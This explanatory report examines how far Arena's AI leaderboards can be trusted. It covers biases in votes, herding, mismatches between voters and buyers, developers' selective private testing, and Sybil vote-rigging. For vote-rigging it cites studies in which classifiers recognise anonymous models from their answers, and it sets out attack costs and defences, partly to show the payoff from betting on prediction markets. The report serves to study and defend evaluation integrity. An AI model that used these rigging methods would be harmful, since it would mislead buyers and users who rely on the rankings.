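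Arena's video board used to run on the chat service Discord, where several people could vote on the same pair of videos. The models' names appeared after two votes, so Arena counted only the votes cast before then. The board is now on Arena's own website, where only the person who wrote the request can vote.

In March 2026, Arena started converting 10% of direct chats, in which a user talks to one model, into battles between two randomly drawn models. The votes from these battles were biased towards the left-hand answer and towards models from the same company as the model used in the earlier turns. In May, Arena corrected for both biases and began counting these votes, but it did not publish the size of either bias.

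The left-hand bias does little harm if every model appears on both sides equally often. Suppose the left-hand answer wins 55% of the time when two models are equally good. Each model then wins 55% of its battles on the left and 45% on the right, which averages to 50%.

The same-company bias doesn't cancel out in this way. If 40% of direct chats use one company's models and 5% use another's, the larger company benefits from the bias in eight times as many conversations, so its existing popularity raises its scores. Users may favor a model from the same company because it continues the conversation in a more consistent style, rather than out of loyalty. Without the correction, the larger company would gain points in either case.

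### How early votes can mislead later ones

Herding means voting a certain way because others have. The Noisy Channel's *Information Cascades Revisited* (2012) describes a classroom game in which herding can be entirely rational. An urn contains either two red marbles and one blue, or two blue and one red, with equal probability. Each student in turn draws a marble, looks at it in secret, puts it back and announces a guess about which colour is in the majority.

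Suppose the first two students both draw red and guess red. The third draws blue. Each red draw doubles the odds that the urn is mostly red, and each blue draw halves them. The third student can infer two red draws from the earlier guesses, so the odds are 2 × 2 × ½ = 2 to 1 in favour of red, and the best guess is red despite the blue marble. The third student would have guessed red with either colour, so the fourth learns nothing from that guess and faces the same choice. From then on everybody guesses red, whatever they draw, which economists call an *information cascade*.

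The cascade may be wrong. If the urn is mostly blue, the first two students both draw red with probability 1/9 and both draw blue with probability 4/9. If their draws differ, the draws cancel out and the next two students start over (assuming a student who sees even odds guesses the color they drew). A wrong cascade therefore forms in one in five cases. If 101 students wrote down their draws in secret instead, the majority would be right more than 99.9% of the time.

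People behave this way in experiments. Anderson and Holt (1997), in *Information Cascades in the Laboratory*, paid people for correct guesses in a similar game. Cascades formed in most rounds where the early guesses made it rational to follow. A few people who trust their own marble can reveal new information and break a wrong cascade, so the one-in-five figure depends on everyone reasoning the same way.

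In *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) studied herding when there is no correct answer. They built a website called Music Lab, where 14,341 people could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands and download the ones they liked. In each of two experiments, about 1,400 people chose songs without any information about others' choices. The rest were randomly assigned to eight separate "worlds" of about 700 people each, where they could see how often earlier visitors to their own world had downloaded each song. All songs started with zero downloads.

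In the first experiment, the songs appeared in a random order. In the second, people in the eight worlds saw them sorted by number of downloads, as on a leaderboard. Salganik and colleagues measured a song's quality by its popularity among the people who chose alone.

In all eight worlds of both experiments, downloads were more concentrated on a few hits than among people who chose alone. The hits also differed from world to world. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible. In *Is Justin Timberlake a Product of Cumulative Advantage?*, Watts gives the example of "Lockdown", which ranked 26th in quality but came first in one world and 40th in another. A song among the five best in quality had only a 50% chance of finishing in the top five.

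Because participants were assigned at random, this is strong evidence that seeing others' choices changes the outcome. The group also checked that the worlds differed by more than chance would explain, by repeatedly splitting the people who chose alone into two halves of about 700. Both effects were larger in the second experiment, but the reason is less certain. Sorting the list made popular songs easier to find as well as showing that they were popular, and the share of participants who were female rose from 36% to 74%.

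Arena's blind battles resemble the condition in which people chose alone, because voters see two answers but no vote counts. A public directory of agents sorted by votes would resemble the second experiment. Suppose it lists 48 agents, and the repair shop's owner tries only the top three. The other 45 get no chance to win her vote, so an agent that was lucky in the first week can stay ahead for months. Visible stakes could influence later stakers in the same way. A platform can avoid much of this by showing agents in random order and hiding totals until the user has voted.

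Rewards for agreement would make the problem worse. In *Information Cascades*, Hung and Plott repeated the experiment with several payment rules, including one that rewarded conformity. Under such a rule, a person who expects the majority to be wrong still earns more by joining it.

### Voters who differ from buyers

Hiding names and vote counts doesn't change who votes. Willison (2025), in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena*, describes Arena's voters as a large community of model enthusiasts. They may well want different things from an agent than a repair shop owner does.

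Suppose 60% of enthusiasts prefer agent A, while 60% of shop owners prefer agent B. If enthusiasts cast 80% of the votes, A wins 56% of them and leads by about 42 Elo points. But if 80% of the eventual buyers were shop owners, B would lead by the same margin among buyers.

Arena has taken several steps to make its mix of requests more useful. It limits how many votes the most frequently repeated prompts can contribute. Together with the removal of other duplicates, this cuts about 10% of all votes. In November 2025 it introduced separate rankings for eight occupational fields, including business, law and medicine. It also created a ranking for expert-level prompts, which make up 5.5% of all prompts. Votes from converted chats have also shifted the mix towards longer and harder requests and more coding.

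These rankings group votes by type of request, not by type of voter. A programmer who tests two agents by asking for a bicycle shop's website is counted in the same category as a bicycle shop owner who asks for one. The programmer might prefer the site with more features, while the owner might prefer the one she can update herself. To correct for this, a platform would have to ask voters about themselves and give more weight to groups that make up a smaller share of voters than of buyers, as pollsters do with groups that rarely answer surveys.

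## Dishonest votes and the money that can be made from them

The third premise, that voters are sincere, holds for the programmer and the shop owner, who want different things from a website but each vote for the site they prefer. It fails when someone votes to move the ranking. In the simplest case, a person acting alone wants a particular model to rise, or a competitor to fall, by a certain date.

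This attacker controls their own requests and votes, and as many accounts as they can afford. (Accounts that belong to one person but are counted as different people are called *Sybil identities*.) They can also study most of the ranked models outside Arena, since developers sell access to them. But they can't choose the two models in a battle or change anyone else's vote.

Blind voting is meant to stop such people, but it hides only the model's name, and the answer can reveal which model wrote it. In 2026 Castle, a bot-detection company, asked Arena's models a series of similar questions and soon noticed that Google's answers tended to open differently from Anthropic's. Castle describes this as a small, informal test. Still, an attacker doesn't have to recognise every model, because they can skip a battle and lose only time. Arena also reveals both names immediately after each vote, so the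 attacker learns whether the guess was right.

### How many false votes it takes

Huang, Nasr and colleagues (2025) estimated how much such an attacker could manipulate a leaderboard in *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*. Three members of Arena's team took part in this research. A different group did the study on removing votes.

The group first tested how easily a program can recognise a model from its answers. It collected 50 answers per prompt from each of 22 models and trained a simple classifier on the words in them. The classifier had to tell one model's answers from a mixture of the others', where guessing would be right half of the time. With well-chosen prompts, it was right more than 95% of the time for most models. Using only the length of an answer still gave an accuracy of about 70%.

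The group then simulated an attack offline, starting from about 1.7 million real votes. The simulated attacker sent requests, voted for the target model whenever the classifier recognised it, and otherwise abstained. The program recalculated the ranking after every 1,000 requests.

| Change in the target's rank | False votes | Requests |
|---|---|---|
| 2nd to 1st | 696 | 45,000 |
| 5th to 4th | 322 | 18,000 |
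| 5th to 1st | 3,127 | 206,000 |
| 129th to 128th | 126 | 10,000 |
| 129th to 125th | 381 | 24,000 |

Pushing the leader down to second place took 557 votes. Models at the bottom were easier to move because they had fewer honest votes.

With 129 models, the target appears in only about one battle in 65, so the attacker needs far more requests than votes. At one request a minute, 45,000 requests would take 750 hours, so the attack requires automation or many helpers.

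The table probably understates how many votes the attacker would cast. Its vote counts match the number of times the target actually appears, so they seem to leave out votes cast by mistake. In 1,000 battles, the target gives about 16 of the 2,000 answers. If the classifier wrongly flags 5% of the rest, as Huang, Nasr and colleagues assumed, it raises about 100 false alarms. The mistaken votes would be spread over many models and barely weaken the attack, but they would give the platform more suspicious activity to notice.

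### Votes between other models

An attacker who votes only when one particular model appears leaves about 99% of battles unused on a board with 190 models. *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (Min, Pang and colleagues, 2025) showed how the attacker could use those battles too.

Suppose the target has 1,200 points and the model just above it has 1,203. If the attacker votes against that rival whenever it meets a third model, the rival's score drops, and the target can overtake it without appearing in any of those battles. The target's own score can also change, because the Bradley-Terry model fits all the scores together. If a model that the target has often beaten gains points, those earlier wins count for more, which raises the target's score.

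In this version of the attack, a classifier guesses which two models are in each battle, and the attacker votes whichever way helps the target most. Min and colleagues tested it on about 1.7 million historical votes covering 129 models. With 20,000 new votes and a classifier that was always right, the target rose about 10 places on average, compared with about 4 when the attacker voted only on the target's battles. The target still rose 5 or 6 places when it never appeared in the simulated battles. Adding 100,000 honest votes from other users hardly reduced the gain.

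Min and colleagues found that a few hundred false votes could be enough to improve a model's rank. They count every battle in which the attacker takes part. By that count, the earlier attack took 45,000 battles, not 696, to move a model from second place to first, so the difference between the two attacks is larger than it seems.

However, the main tests promoted models from around 92nd place, where a few points can move a model several ranks. Someone who has bet on which model comes first gains nothing from moving a model from 92nd to 82nd. The table above is a better guide to what that person would need.

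Min and colleagues also ran a more realistic test with 25 models and about 23,000 votes in English, in which the classifier sometimes guessed wrong. The stronger version of their attack raised the target model about 5 places, while an attacker who voted only on the target's battles raised it about 2, even though that attacker recognised it every time. The classifier also worked on answers from the real platform, where it correctly identified between 22 and 30 of every 30 answers for three models.

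Neither group cast false votes on the live leaderboard, and both warned Arena in the summer or autumn of 2024, before publishing.

### What defences cost an attacker

Huang, Nasr and colleagues express the cost of an attack as

cost = (N / m) × price per account + N × price per action + cost of the classifier,

where N is the number of actions (requests or votes), m is the number the platform allows per account, and N / m is rounded up. Without defences, one free account is enough, and the attacker pays only for the classifier, which the group priced at $440. Each defence raises one of the other terms:

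| Defence | Effect on the attacker | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Login tied to an email address or phone number | each account costs money | honest users may behave differently when they aren't anonymous |
| Limit on actions per account | more accounts needed | a low limit also blocks keen honest users |
| CAPTCHA for each vote | each action costs money | paid services solve CAPTCHAs |
| Rejecting repeated requests | about $2.20 for each new request | less effective if the classifier works on new requests |
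| Test for unusual voting patterns | more accounts needed | attackers can imitate honest voters |

Rejecting repeated requests seems to be the strongest defence, but an attacker might avoid most of the expense it would add. If all 45,000 requests had to be new, the attacker would pay about $99,000. That estimate is based on training a new classifier for each request, which may not be necessary, because Min and colleagues' classifier picked the right model out of 25 about 79% of the time on requests it had never seen.

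The test for unusual patterns starts from the probability P that an honest user would make each of a voter's choices, x₁ to xₙ. It then calculates

T = −2 ln(P(x₁) × P(x₂) × … × P(xₙ)).

Unlikely choices make T larger. The platform simulates many honest voters and flags a real voter if fewer than 1% of them have a T at least as large. By design, it also flags about one honest voter in a hundred. The test caught attackers who voted at random when the target was absent, but not those who followed the public leaderboard in those battles.

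One defense is to publish slightly altered scores. An attacker who bases votes on them then votes differently from honest users and becomes easier to detect. But anyone using the leaderboard to choose a model also sees the altered scores, and the more noise the platform adds, the further models move in the rankings.

Min and colleagues tested three defences in their own simulations. Temporarily suspending users who cast the same vote 100 times in a row removed about 80% of the gain from the crudest attack. A test for unusual voting patterns detected one of their two stronger attacks, but mixing in some ordinary votes lowered the detection rate to 20% and reduced the attacker's gain by less than 15%. The other attack was hard to detect even without ordinary votes mixed in.

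The third defence discards votes with surprising results. Its strictest setting drops any vote in which a model loses despite a predicted chance of winning above 70%, but the attackers still gained 6 or 7 places. The filter also damages the ranking. If one model wins 75% of honest votes against another, the filter deletes all of its losses, and the record shows it winning every battle. However, the filter would have deleted the two upsets that decided first place in the vote-removal study.

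When Huang, Nasr and colleagues contacted Arena, it already had bot protection from Cloudflare, limits on how fast users could vote and a system for finding malicious users. By the time they published their results, it was adding Google's reCAPTCHA and a login. LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy*, an older version of the rules, lists Sybil attacks as a concern and describes further statistical checks as planned. According to Arena, votes from converted direct chats have increased the daily total considerably, so an attacker now needs more false votes for the same effect.

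In its May 2024 policy, LMSYS (2024) promised to publish its method for identifying suspicious users. Publishing the method would let outsiders check whether it is fair, but it would also help attackers avoid detection. Arena's current policy does not include this promise.

The realistic aim of these measures is to make an attack cost more than it can earn. Huang, Nasr and colleagues don't expect any of them to stop a well-funded attacker, who could hire many real people to vote.

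### Bets on Arena's ranking

Polymarket and Kalshi, two prediction markets, give people with no connection to an AI company a reason to move Arena's ranking. Both sell contracts that pay $1 if a stated event happens and nothing otherwise. A price of 20 cents therefore implies a chance of about 20%. Each market needs a *settlement source*, the published fact or figure that decides who wins, and their monthly contracts on the best AI model use Arena's text leaderboard. DeFi Rate gives the rules for December 2026:

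| | Kalshi | Polymarket |
|---|---|---|
| Traders bet on | a named model | a company |
| Time of the check on 31 December | 10 a.m. Eastern Time | noon Eastern Time |
| Leaderboard | text, without style control | text, without style control |
| Main criterion | the model's best possible rank, given its margin of error | the rank shown on the board |
| Tiebreakers | score, then number of votes, then earlier release | score before rounding, then alphabetical order of companies |

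Polymarket excludes models whose only rating comes from Arena's AI judge. If the leaderboard is offline at noon, Polymarket waits until it is back online.

These rules don't account for the uncertainty that Arena reports. Several models can share a best possible rank of first, and Kalshi then pays on the one with the highest score. A trader can make as much from a lead of a tenth of a point as from a lead of 50 points, even though the smaller lead doesn't help a buyer judge quality.

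The two markets also require different manipulations. On 24 November 2026, Google's Gemini 4 models held the top three places, with Argon 11 points and Neon 16 points behind Carbon. Lifting Argon by 12 points would have changed the leading model, and so the result of Kalshi's contracts, but Google would still have won on Polymarket. Another company could have won there only if its best model had gained more than 16 points on Carbon.

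A rough estimate from the Bradley-Terry formula is that a model with 10,000 honest votes against opponents of about its own strength needs about 480 extra wins to gain 16 points. A model with 1,000 votes, the minimum Arena requires before listing it, needs only about 50.

The attacker also has to find the model. If it appears in 1% of battles, casting 480 votes on it takes about 48,000 requests. Arena's April 2026 policy allowed new and leading models to appear in battles more often. This lets Arena measure them faster but also gives an attacker more chances to vote on them.

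### Why trading volume is not the profit available

The amount of trading has fallen sharply since the winter of 2025–26, according to DeFi Rate's figures:

| Month | Polymarket volume | Kalshi volume |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | $36.3 million | $0.47 million |
| February 2026 | $22.5 million | $3.23 million |
| June 2026 | $22.3 million | $0.06 million |
| August 2026 | $3.3 million | $0.16 million |
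| October 2026 | $4.2 million | $0.10 million |

An attacker could never have won close to $36.3 million. Volume counts every trade, so a contract that changes hands five times is counted five times. The total also includes trades in companies with no realistic chance of winning. Struct's *will mistral ai have the top ai model on december 31* shows that 531 traders traded $447,000 in the contract on the French company Mistral for December 2025, a month that Google won. Kalshi's figures count each contract at its face value of $1, even if the buyer paid one cent.

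An attacker's potential winnings depend on how much other people will bet against them. On 24 November, the price on Polymarket implied a 1.45% chance for Anthropic. At that price, winning $50,000 would have required about 50,700 contracts, and the traders on the other side would together have had to risk $50,000 to earn about $740. Few traders would accept that, and large purchases would push up the price.

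Manipulation is more profitable when the race is closer. Suppose a company has a 20% chance of finishing first, and an attacker buys 60,000 contracts that each pay $1 if it does. The purchase pushes up the price, so the contracts cost an average of 25 cents each, or $15,000 in total. In an example from Castle, manipulation raises the chance of winning from 20% to 70%. The expected payout is then 0.7 × $60,000 = $42,000, which leaves an expected profit of $27,000 before the cost of the votes.

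The next table uses the 45,000 requests from the simulation and assumes that each account costs $2 and allows 50 requests:

| Defences | Cost of the attack | Expected profit |
|---|---|---|
| None | $440 | $26,560 |
| Login and a limit per account | $2,240 | $24,760 |
| The same, plus $2.20 for each new request | $101,240 | −$74,240 |

Accounts are too cheap in this example to deter anyone, so the result depends on whether new requests really cost $2.20 each. If a general classifier avoids that cost, the platform has to find the false votes before the market settles. Suppose it does so with probability d, in which case the company's chance returns to 20%. The attack in the second row stops paying when

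$60,000 × (0.7 − 0.5d) = $17,240,

or d = 0.83. Arena would have to catch such an attack in time in about five cases out of six.

The calculation leaves out the risk of prosecution or of losing the betting account, which would deter some people. But these markets return every month, and Castle points out that an attacker can reuse the same accounts and software for several bets, so later attacks cost less than the first.

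### When the settlement figure moves

False votes can make money even if they are soon removed. In June 2026, the song "Earrings" by Malcolm Todd suddenly reached the top of Spotify's daily US chart. Kalshi had a contract on whether Todd would have a number one that month, and traders had put the chance at about 2.5%. Kalshi paid those who had bet that he would. Spotify later removed more than 500,000 artificial streams and moved the song down to fourth place. By Castle's estimate, the winners could have made about 20 times their stake.

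There is no public proof that anyone bought the streams to win the bet, and no evidence that Todd was involved. But the case shows that a market can pay out on a false figure before the source corrects it. Castle recommends delaying settlement while the source checks for fraud and limiting the size of a market to what an attack would cost, but checking a live leaderboard once, at a fixed hour, provides neither safeguard.

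Bitcoin provides more systematic evidence. In February 2026, Polymarket introduced contracts on whether Bitcoin's price would rise or fall over five minutes. Economists examined about 13,500 of these periods up to early April, along with trading on Binance, a large cryptocurrency exchange. Traders trying to win their bets by moving the price would do so mainly while the outcome was still open, and the price would return afterwards.

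The data fit both predictions. When the odds were close to even about ten seconds before a contract ended, order flow on Binance in the final ten seconds was nearly four times as high as when one side was almost certain to win. In the close cases, about a quarter of the final price movement reversed within the next ten seconds, compared with about 8% in the one-sided cases. In 11 periods, a five-minute and a fifteen-minute contract ended at the same time, both with close odds. Order flow in these periods was about 48 times the level in ordinary one-sided periods, although 11 cases are too few for a precise estimate.

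This is good evidence that the bets affected the price that settled them. Deliberate manipulation is less certain, because the data don't show the traders' motives. Someone who buys Bitcoin to hedge a bet and sells it afterwards could produce a similar pattern.

The effect was much weaker for the fifteen-minute contracts before the five-minute ones existed. Order flow rose by only about 27% in close cases, with no additional reversal. The economists' model predicts that manipulation becomes less profitable as contracts get longer, because a final push is less likely to decide the outcome. By that logic, most monthly contracts on Arena would be poor targets unless two companies are nearly tied on the last day. But votes stay in Arena's record, so an attacker there could start weeks earlier.

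### A disputed attempt on Arena

A user of an online forum claimed to have manipulated Arena's ranking and profited from bets on it. The post has disappeared, reportedly at Arena's request, but replies survive. The profit was $15,000 from two markets according to one reply, and $10,000 according to another.

Arena denied that such an attack would work. According to replies quoting its statement, it argued that a simple script would not get past its protections and that attackers might not notice when it filtered out their votes. It also promised to publish a test in which this kind of attack failed. One critic replied that Arena had described its defences only in general terms and had not said that it found and blocked these particular votes.

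The surviving discussion contains no proof for either side, because it documents neither the votes nor the bets. Even a record of winning bets would not prove that the votes were dishonest, since the model might have come first on honest votes.

Arena stated in a note in Huang, Nasr and colleagues' paper that it knew of no attempts to manipulate the leaderboard. This is weak evidence that none had occurred, since the most capable attackers in the simulations cast votes that looked honest.

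Arena's policy and changelog updates don't state how many votes it rejects as false or how many false votes it fails to catch. Both numbers would help show how serious the problem is. Castle considers the current cost of moving the ranking unknown, and outsiders can't easily work it out. In 2025 LMArena promised to release all votes behind the public leaderboard from July of that year, but under its current policy Arena promises to release only a fraction of its data. Even a full list of models and results would not reveal which votes came from the same person.

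Arena could estimate how many false votes its filters miss by planting some itself and removing them before it calculates the scores. Suppose the filters caught 90% of the planted votes and also rejected 900 other votes a day, all of them false. About 100 more false votes would then be getting through each day. This estimate would be too low if real attackers imitated honest voters better than Arena's testers did.

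## How developers influence the rankings of their own systems

A ranking can be biased even if every vote is sincere. Developers choose which systems to enter and, to some extent, which scores to publish, while the platform decides how often each system appears. The fourth premise is that this sampling is fair. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) tested this premise on about 2 million Arena battles and the records of 243 models from 42 developers.

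Eight of the 13 authors work at Cohere, an AI company whose models compete on Arena. They disclose that they began the study after noticing that one of those models seemed to appear less often than its rivals. Arena answered their claims one by one.

### Private tests before release

Arena lets developers test unreleased models under codenames. To find out which developers did this, Singh and colleagues collected 5,864 battles between January and March 2025 and asked the models to identify themselves. On the text board they found 27 private variants from Meta, 10 from Google, 7 from Amazon and none from universities. Meta had another 16 on the board for questions about images.

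A model can give the wrong origin when asked who made it, and some of Arena's own experimental systems identified themselves as ChatGPT. The group could not identify the makers of 14 other models. Meta may also have been testing more models than usual because it was about to release Llama 4. But Arena's reply did not dispute the count.

Rapid changes in first place also suggest parallel testing. Google took the lead on 14 November 2024, OpenAI took it on 20 November, and Google regained it a day later with a different model. A developer is unlikely to produce two leading models in a week unless it is already testing several.

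Singh and colleagues called this an undisclosed policy that favoured a few large companies. Arena replied that the policy had been public since March 2024 and that any developer could submit as many variants as the platform could hold. The published rules support part of each claim. Under the 2024 policy, LMSYS added an unreleased model anonymously, shared the result only with its developer and then removed the model, which the developer could also withdraw early. But LMArena only later added an explicit statement that everyone may test multiple variants, as Arena had promised in its reply. Before then, a small lab could easily have read the rules without realising that a competitor might test 27 variants.

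Arena also pointed out that it had helped Cohere test nine unreleased models since January 2025, two to three times as many as for OpenAI or xAI. That is weak evidence of equal access, because Cohere had never tested models privately before and submitted several of the nine for the study.

### The best of 27 variants

In its first response, Arena said it publishes only the score of the model a developer releases, so developers cannot just report their highest test score. Willison objected that this misses the main problem, because a developer can test dozens of variants and release whichever scores highest.

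Suppose a developer tests 27 equally good variants. Each variant's measured score is its true score plus luck. For a model with *n* votes against opponents of similar strength, the standard error is about 347/√*n* points, or 6.3 points after 3,000 votes. The highest of 27 independent draws from a normal distribution is on average 2.0 standard errors above the mean, so the best-scoring variant will be rated about 13 points too high. This is more than the 11 points between Google's two leading models in November 2026.

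This advantage disappears if Arena scores the chosen variant again on fresh votes alone. If Arena adds the fresh votes to the old ones, the advantage shrinks more slowly:

remaining excess = 13 × old votes / (old votes + fresh votes).

About 6 points remain after 3,000 fresh votes, and about 1 point after 27,000.

Arena largely agrees with Singh and colleagues about identical variants. For 50 variants with 3,000 votes each, Arena's simulation gave an excess of 11 points. Singh and colleagues calculated 18, using an approximation that overestimates the excess when there are few variants. The exact value is about 14.

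The effect is larger when the variants differ in their true scores. If those true scores have a standard deviation of 20 points, the measured scores have a standard deviation of √(20² + 6.3²) = 21 points, and the best of 27 variants scores about 42 points above the average variant. True differences account for 20²/21², or 91%, of that lead.

| Expected lead of the chosen variant over the average variant | Identical variants | True scores vary by 20 points |
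|---|---|---|
| In the private tests | 13 | 42 |
| On fresh votes alone | 0 | 38 |
| On 3,000 old and 3,000 fresh votes together | 6 | 40 |

Nobody outside the companies knows how much their variants differ. The study originally estimated that testing 20 variants gained a company 100 points. Arena objected in a technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, that this number depended entirely on an arbitrary choice of how much the variants differed. The revised estimate is about 50 points, which still depends on an assumed difference.

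Singh and colleagues also ran two small tests on the real platform. They submitted the same Cohere model twice under different names, and the copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them. Arena replied that the margins of error, about 20 points each, overlapped. They do overlap, but the selection effect relies on such chance differences. A developer that published only the higher score would gain four places by luck. In the second test, two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them. That gap is probably too large to be luck alone, but a single pair is weak evidence of how much variants usually differ.

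The more important disagreement is about the 38 points that remain on fresh votes. Arena argues in its note that helping developers find their best model is part of a benchmark's job. It called it "a positive thing" if testing helps models fit the preferences of millions of people, in a statement quoted by The Decoder.

The argument holds to the extent that the variants differ in quality. If half of the variation in their true scores came from tone and formatting, about 19 of the 38 points would come from style. Retesting would still reproduce all 38, because it removes luck but not the popularity bias that new voters share with the old ones. The chat version of Llama 4 that Meta tuned for voters reached second place partly through its style, and collecting more votes of the same kind would not have revealed this.

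### Which models appear and which disappear

On one day in January 2025, an unreleased Google model appeared in 52 of the 152 battles that Singh and colleagues sampled, or 34%. The highest daily figure for a model from Allen AI, a non-profit research institute, was 6 of 175, or 3%. Picking each developer's highest day exaggerates the rates, because it favors days when chance pushed them up, but chance can't explain a tenfold difference. Arena confirmed that it shows the best models more often, whoever makes them, to give users a better experience.

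Appearing more often narrows the margin of error on a model's score and gives its developer more data, but it doesn't raise the expected score. Removing a model can change the order of the rankings if users' requests change over time. Singh and colleagues showed this in a simulation with four models and two kinds of task, where the second kind gradually replaced the first. Model D usually lost to B and C on the first kind of task but beat them 80% and 90% of the time, respectively, on the second. When the researchers removed D halfway through, the rankings included its early losses but not the wins it would have had later, so B and C ranked too high.

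Requests on Arena do change over time. The share in languages other than English rose from 24% in April 2023 to 44% in January 2025. But the group chose the simulation's win rates to illustrate the problem and did not measure how much removals had distorted Arena's real scores.

By spring 2025, 205 of the 243 public models had almost stopped appearing in battles, although Arena officially listed only 47 as retired. Open models, which anyone can download, disappeared slightly more often than proprietary ones (88–89% versus 80%). Because the difference is small, the lack of notice seems the more serious complaint. Arena promised to mark retired models clearly.

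### Training on votes

Each battle also gives the two developers a real user's request, which they can use for training. A developer that hosts its own model sees every request the model receives, while one whose model runs elsewhere could ask Arena for up to 20% of the data on its model. Testing more variants brings in more data. Cohere's share of requests, for example, rose from 5.9% with one private variant to 19.4% with three.

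Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI had received 20.4% of all the data and Google 19.2%. Arena disputed their figure of 8.8% for open models, citing official statistics that gave these models 40.9% of battles. The figures differ because the two sides defined "open" differently. The revised study gives 8.9% to fully open-source models and 29.7% to models that people can download under more restrictive licences, a total of 38.6%, which is close to Arena's figure.

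Old requests are useful for training partly because users repeat them. Of the requests that Cohere's models received in December 2024, users repeated 7.3% word for word in January.

To measure the benefit of training on Arena data, the group trained three copies of a small Cohere model for the same number of steps, each with a different share of that data. An AI judge then compared their answers with those of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard, a fixed set of 500 difficult requests from Arena users.

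| Share of Arena data in training | Win rate on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU, a general knowledge test |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate rose by 112% in relative terms, while general knowledge did not improve. Some of the gain may come from practice with ordinary conversations, which any large collection of chats could provide.

Arena objected that ArenaHard uses an AI judge instead of human votes, so the experiment doesn't show a 112% gain on the live board. That objection was fair in 2025, but in October 2026 Arena reported running a similar experiment with human voters. It trained an image model, FLUX.2-dev, on 5 million Arena votes along with rewards for meeting explicit criteria, and the model rose to second place on the live text-to-image board.

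This is good evidence that vote data can help a model rise in Arena's rankings, at least for pictures. It doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the votes and how much from the explicit criteria, or whether the pictures got better in ways that matter to people who don't vote on Arena.

### Rules since the study

Arena rejected the study's proposal to publish the scores of all private variants, arguing that such scores make no sense for models the public can't try. It did agree to mark a score as provisional if the developer had tested more than ten models in parallel, and to keep the label until the released model had 2,000 fresh votes. It later extended such a label to all scores from anonymous pre-release tests. The label warns readers but doesn't correct a score that was inflated by luck. If Arena counts 2,000 old votes along with the 2,000 fresh ones, half of the original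 inflation remains when the label comes off.

Arena's April 2026 policy requires a developer that gets a score before release to make the same model public within two weeks and keep it available to Arena for at least 30 days (Arena, 2026). But the developer can still test 27 variants and release the one that scores highest, and Arena still invites users to try unreleased models under codenames.

Willison asked for each leading model to have a footnote giving the number of variants its developer tested and the scores of those it didn't release. Readers could then do the calculation above themselves. A developer with 27 nearly equal scores was probably lucky in its choice, while one whose whole family scored high probably has good models.

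Willison also discusses AI researcher Andrej Karpathy's suggestion to rank models by their usage on OpenRouter, a service that gives companies access to models from many developers. These customers use the models for real work, so they have a reason to choose well. But a single large customer could shift the ranking by switching models, and developers can increase usage by lowering their prices. In April 2025, a free version of a DeepSeek model was in OpenRouter's top five.

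### Money from the companies it ranks

In September 2025 Arena began selling AI labs and other businesses evaluations with detailed results based on its users' votes and conversations. Constantin reports that Arena's revenue had reached an annual rate of $100 million by June 2026. The rate was $30 million when Arena announced a funding round that January, according to *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B*.

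The worry is that Arena has a reason to keep its largest customers happy. Its usage-based pricing, with no fixed subscription, adds to this because a developer that disliked its ranking could cut its spending almost immediately.

In March 2026 TechCrunch asked Arena's founders whether taking money from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic was a conflict of interest. Equity's *The PhD students who became the judges of the AI industry* (2026) summarises their answer as "structural neutrality", meaning that users' votes determine the scores and open-source code processes the votes.

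That protects the calculation of scores, but Arena still decides how often each model appears, which votes to reject as suspicious, and how much weight to give length or factual accuracy. Any of these decisions could favour a customer without changing a vote. There is no public evidence that a customer has bought a better score this way. The unequal sampling that Singh and colleagues found predates the paid service, so fees from that service can't explain it.

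The published lists of Arena's investors don't include OpenAI, Google or Anthropic, although TechCrunch calls the ranked companies Arena's "backers". Felicis and the University of California's investment office led the $150 million round in January 2026, according to Cooley's *LMArena Secures $150 Million Series A* (2026). Lightspeed and Khosla Ventures led the $200 million round in October, which valued Arena at $3.1 billion. Salesforce's and Dell's funds also took part. These lists don't rule out indirect interests, since a venture fund can own shares in both Arena and a company that Arena ranks.

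Arena also ranks its own product. In October 2026 it released a new version of Max, a router that sends each request to a suitable model, and advertised Max's performance in Arena's agent ranking. Arena sets the rules of a ranking it competes in, which is a more direct conflict of interest than selling evaluations to other competitors.

Outsiders can check some of Arena's work by running its ranking code, Arena-Rank, on votes that Arena has released. LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data*, for example, came with 140,000 conversations from April to July 2025. But Arena chooses which data to release, and Singh and colleagues found that its public datasets left out battles with private variants. An outsider could therefore reproduce a score without learning that it was the best score among 27 private variants. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) counts Chatbot Arena among "private evaluators",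 its term for organisations that hide some or all of their evaluation process.

The best independent check so far is to visit the site like any other user and record which models appear, as Singh and colleagues did. With about 5,900 battles, an outsider can estimate a 3% appearance rate to within half a percentage point. This method can reveal unequal sampling and many of the private variants, but not the private scores or the votes that Arena rejects. An auditor would need access to Arena's complete records to check those.

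### Choosing among harnesses

A developer that enters an agent can vary the harness as well as the model. Five versions of a model and 40 versions of a harness make 200 combinations. If all of them were equally good, the luckiest would score about 2.7 standard errors too high, compared with 2.0 for the best of 27. The boost from luck grows slowly with the number of attempts, so the larger danger is that some harnesses may suit voters much better than others. If varying the harness doubled the spread of true scores from 20 to 40 points, the best of 27 variants would still lead the average variant by about 79 points on fresh votes.

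Trying a new harness is also cheaper than training a new model. A developer might rewrite the agent's instructions in an afternoon so that it sends the repair shop's owner a longer, friendlier report. The platform couldn't collect thousands of votes on each of 200 combinations, but the developer could use an AI judge to pick the five most promising and submit only those. A limit on private tests would not affect this first round of selection.

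Arena's agent ranking avoids part of the problem because it compares models within Arena's own system and doesn't rank developers' harnesses. On a board that ranks whole agents, a rule that the released model must match the tested one would still let developers change the harness. Suppose the tested agent builds five booking sites for each request and submits the best. After the vote, the developer switches to a cheaper harness that builds only one. The model is the same, but customers no longer get the agent that won the votes. Arena's HarnessTax study found large cost differences between harnesses, so developers have a financial reason to make this kind of switch.

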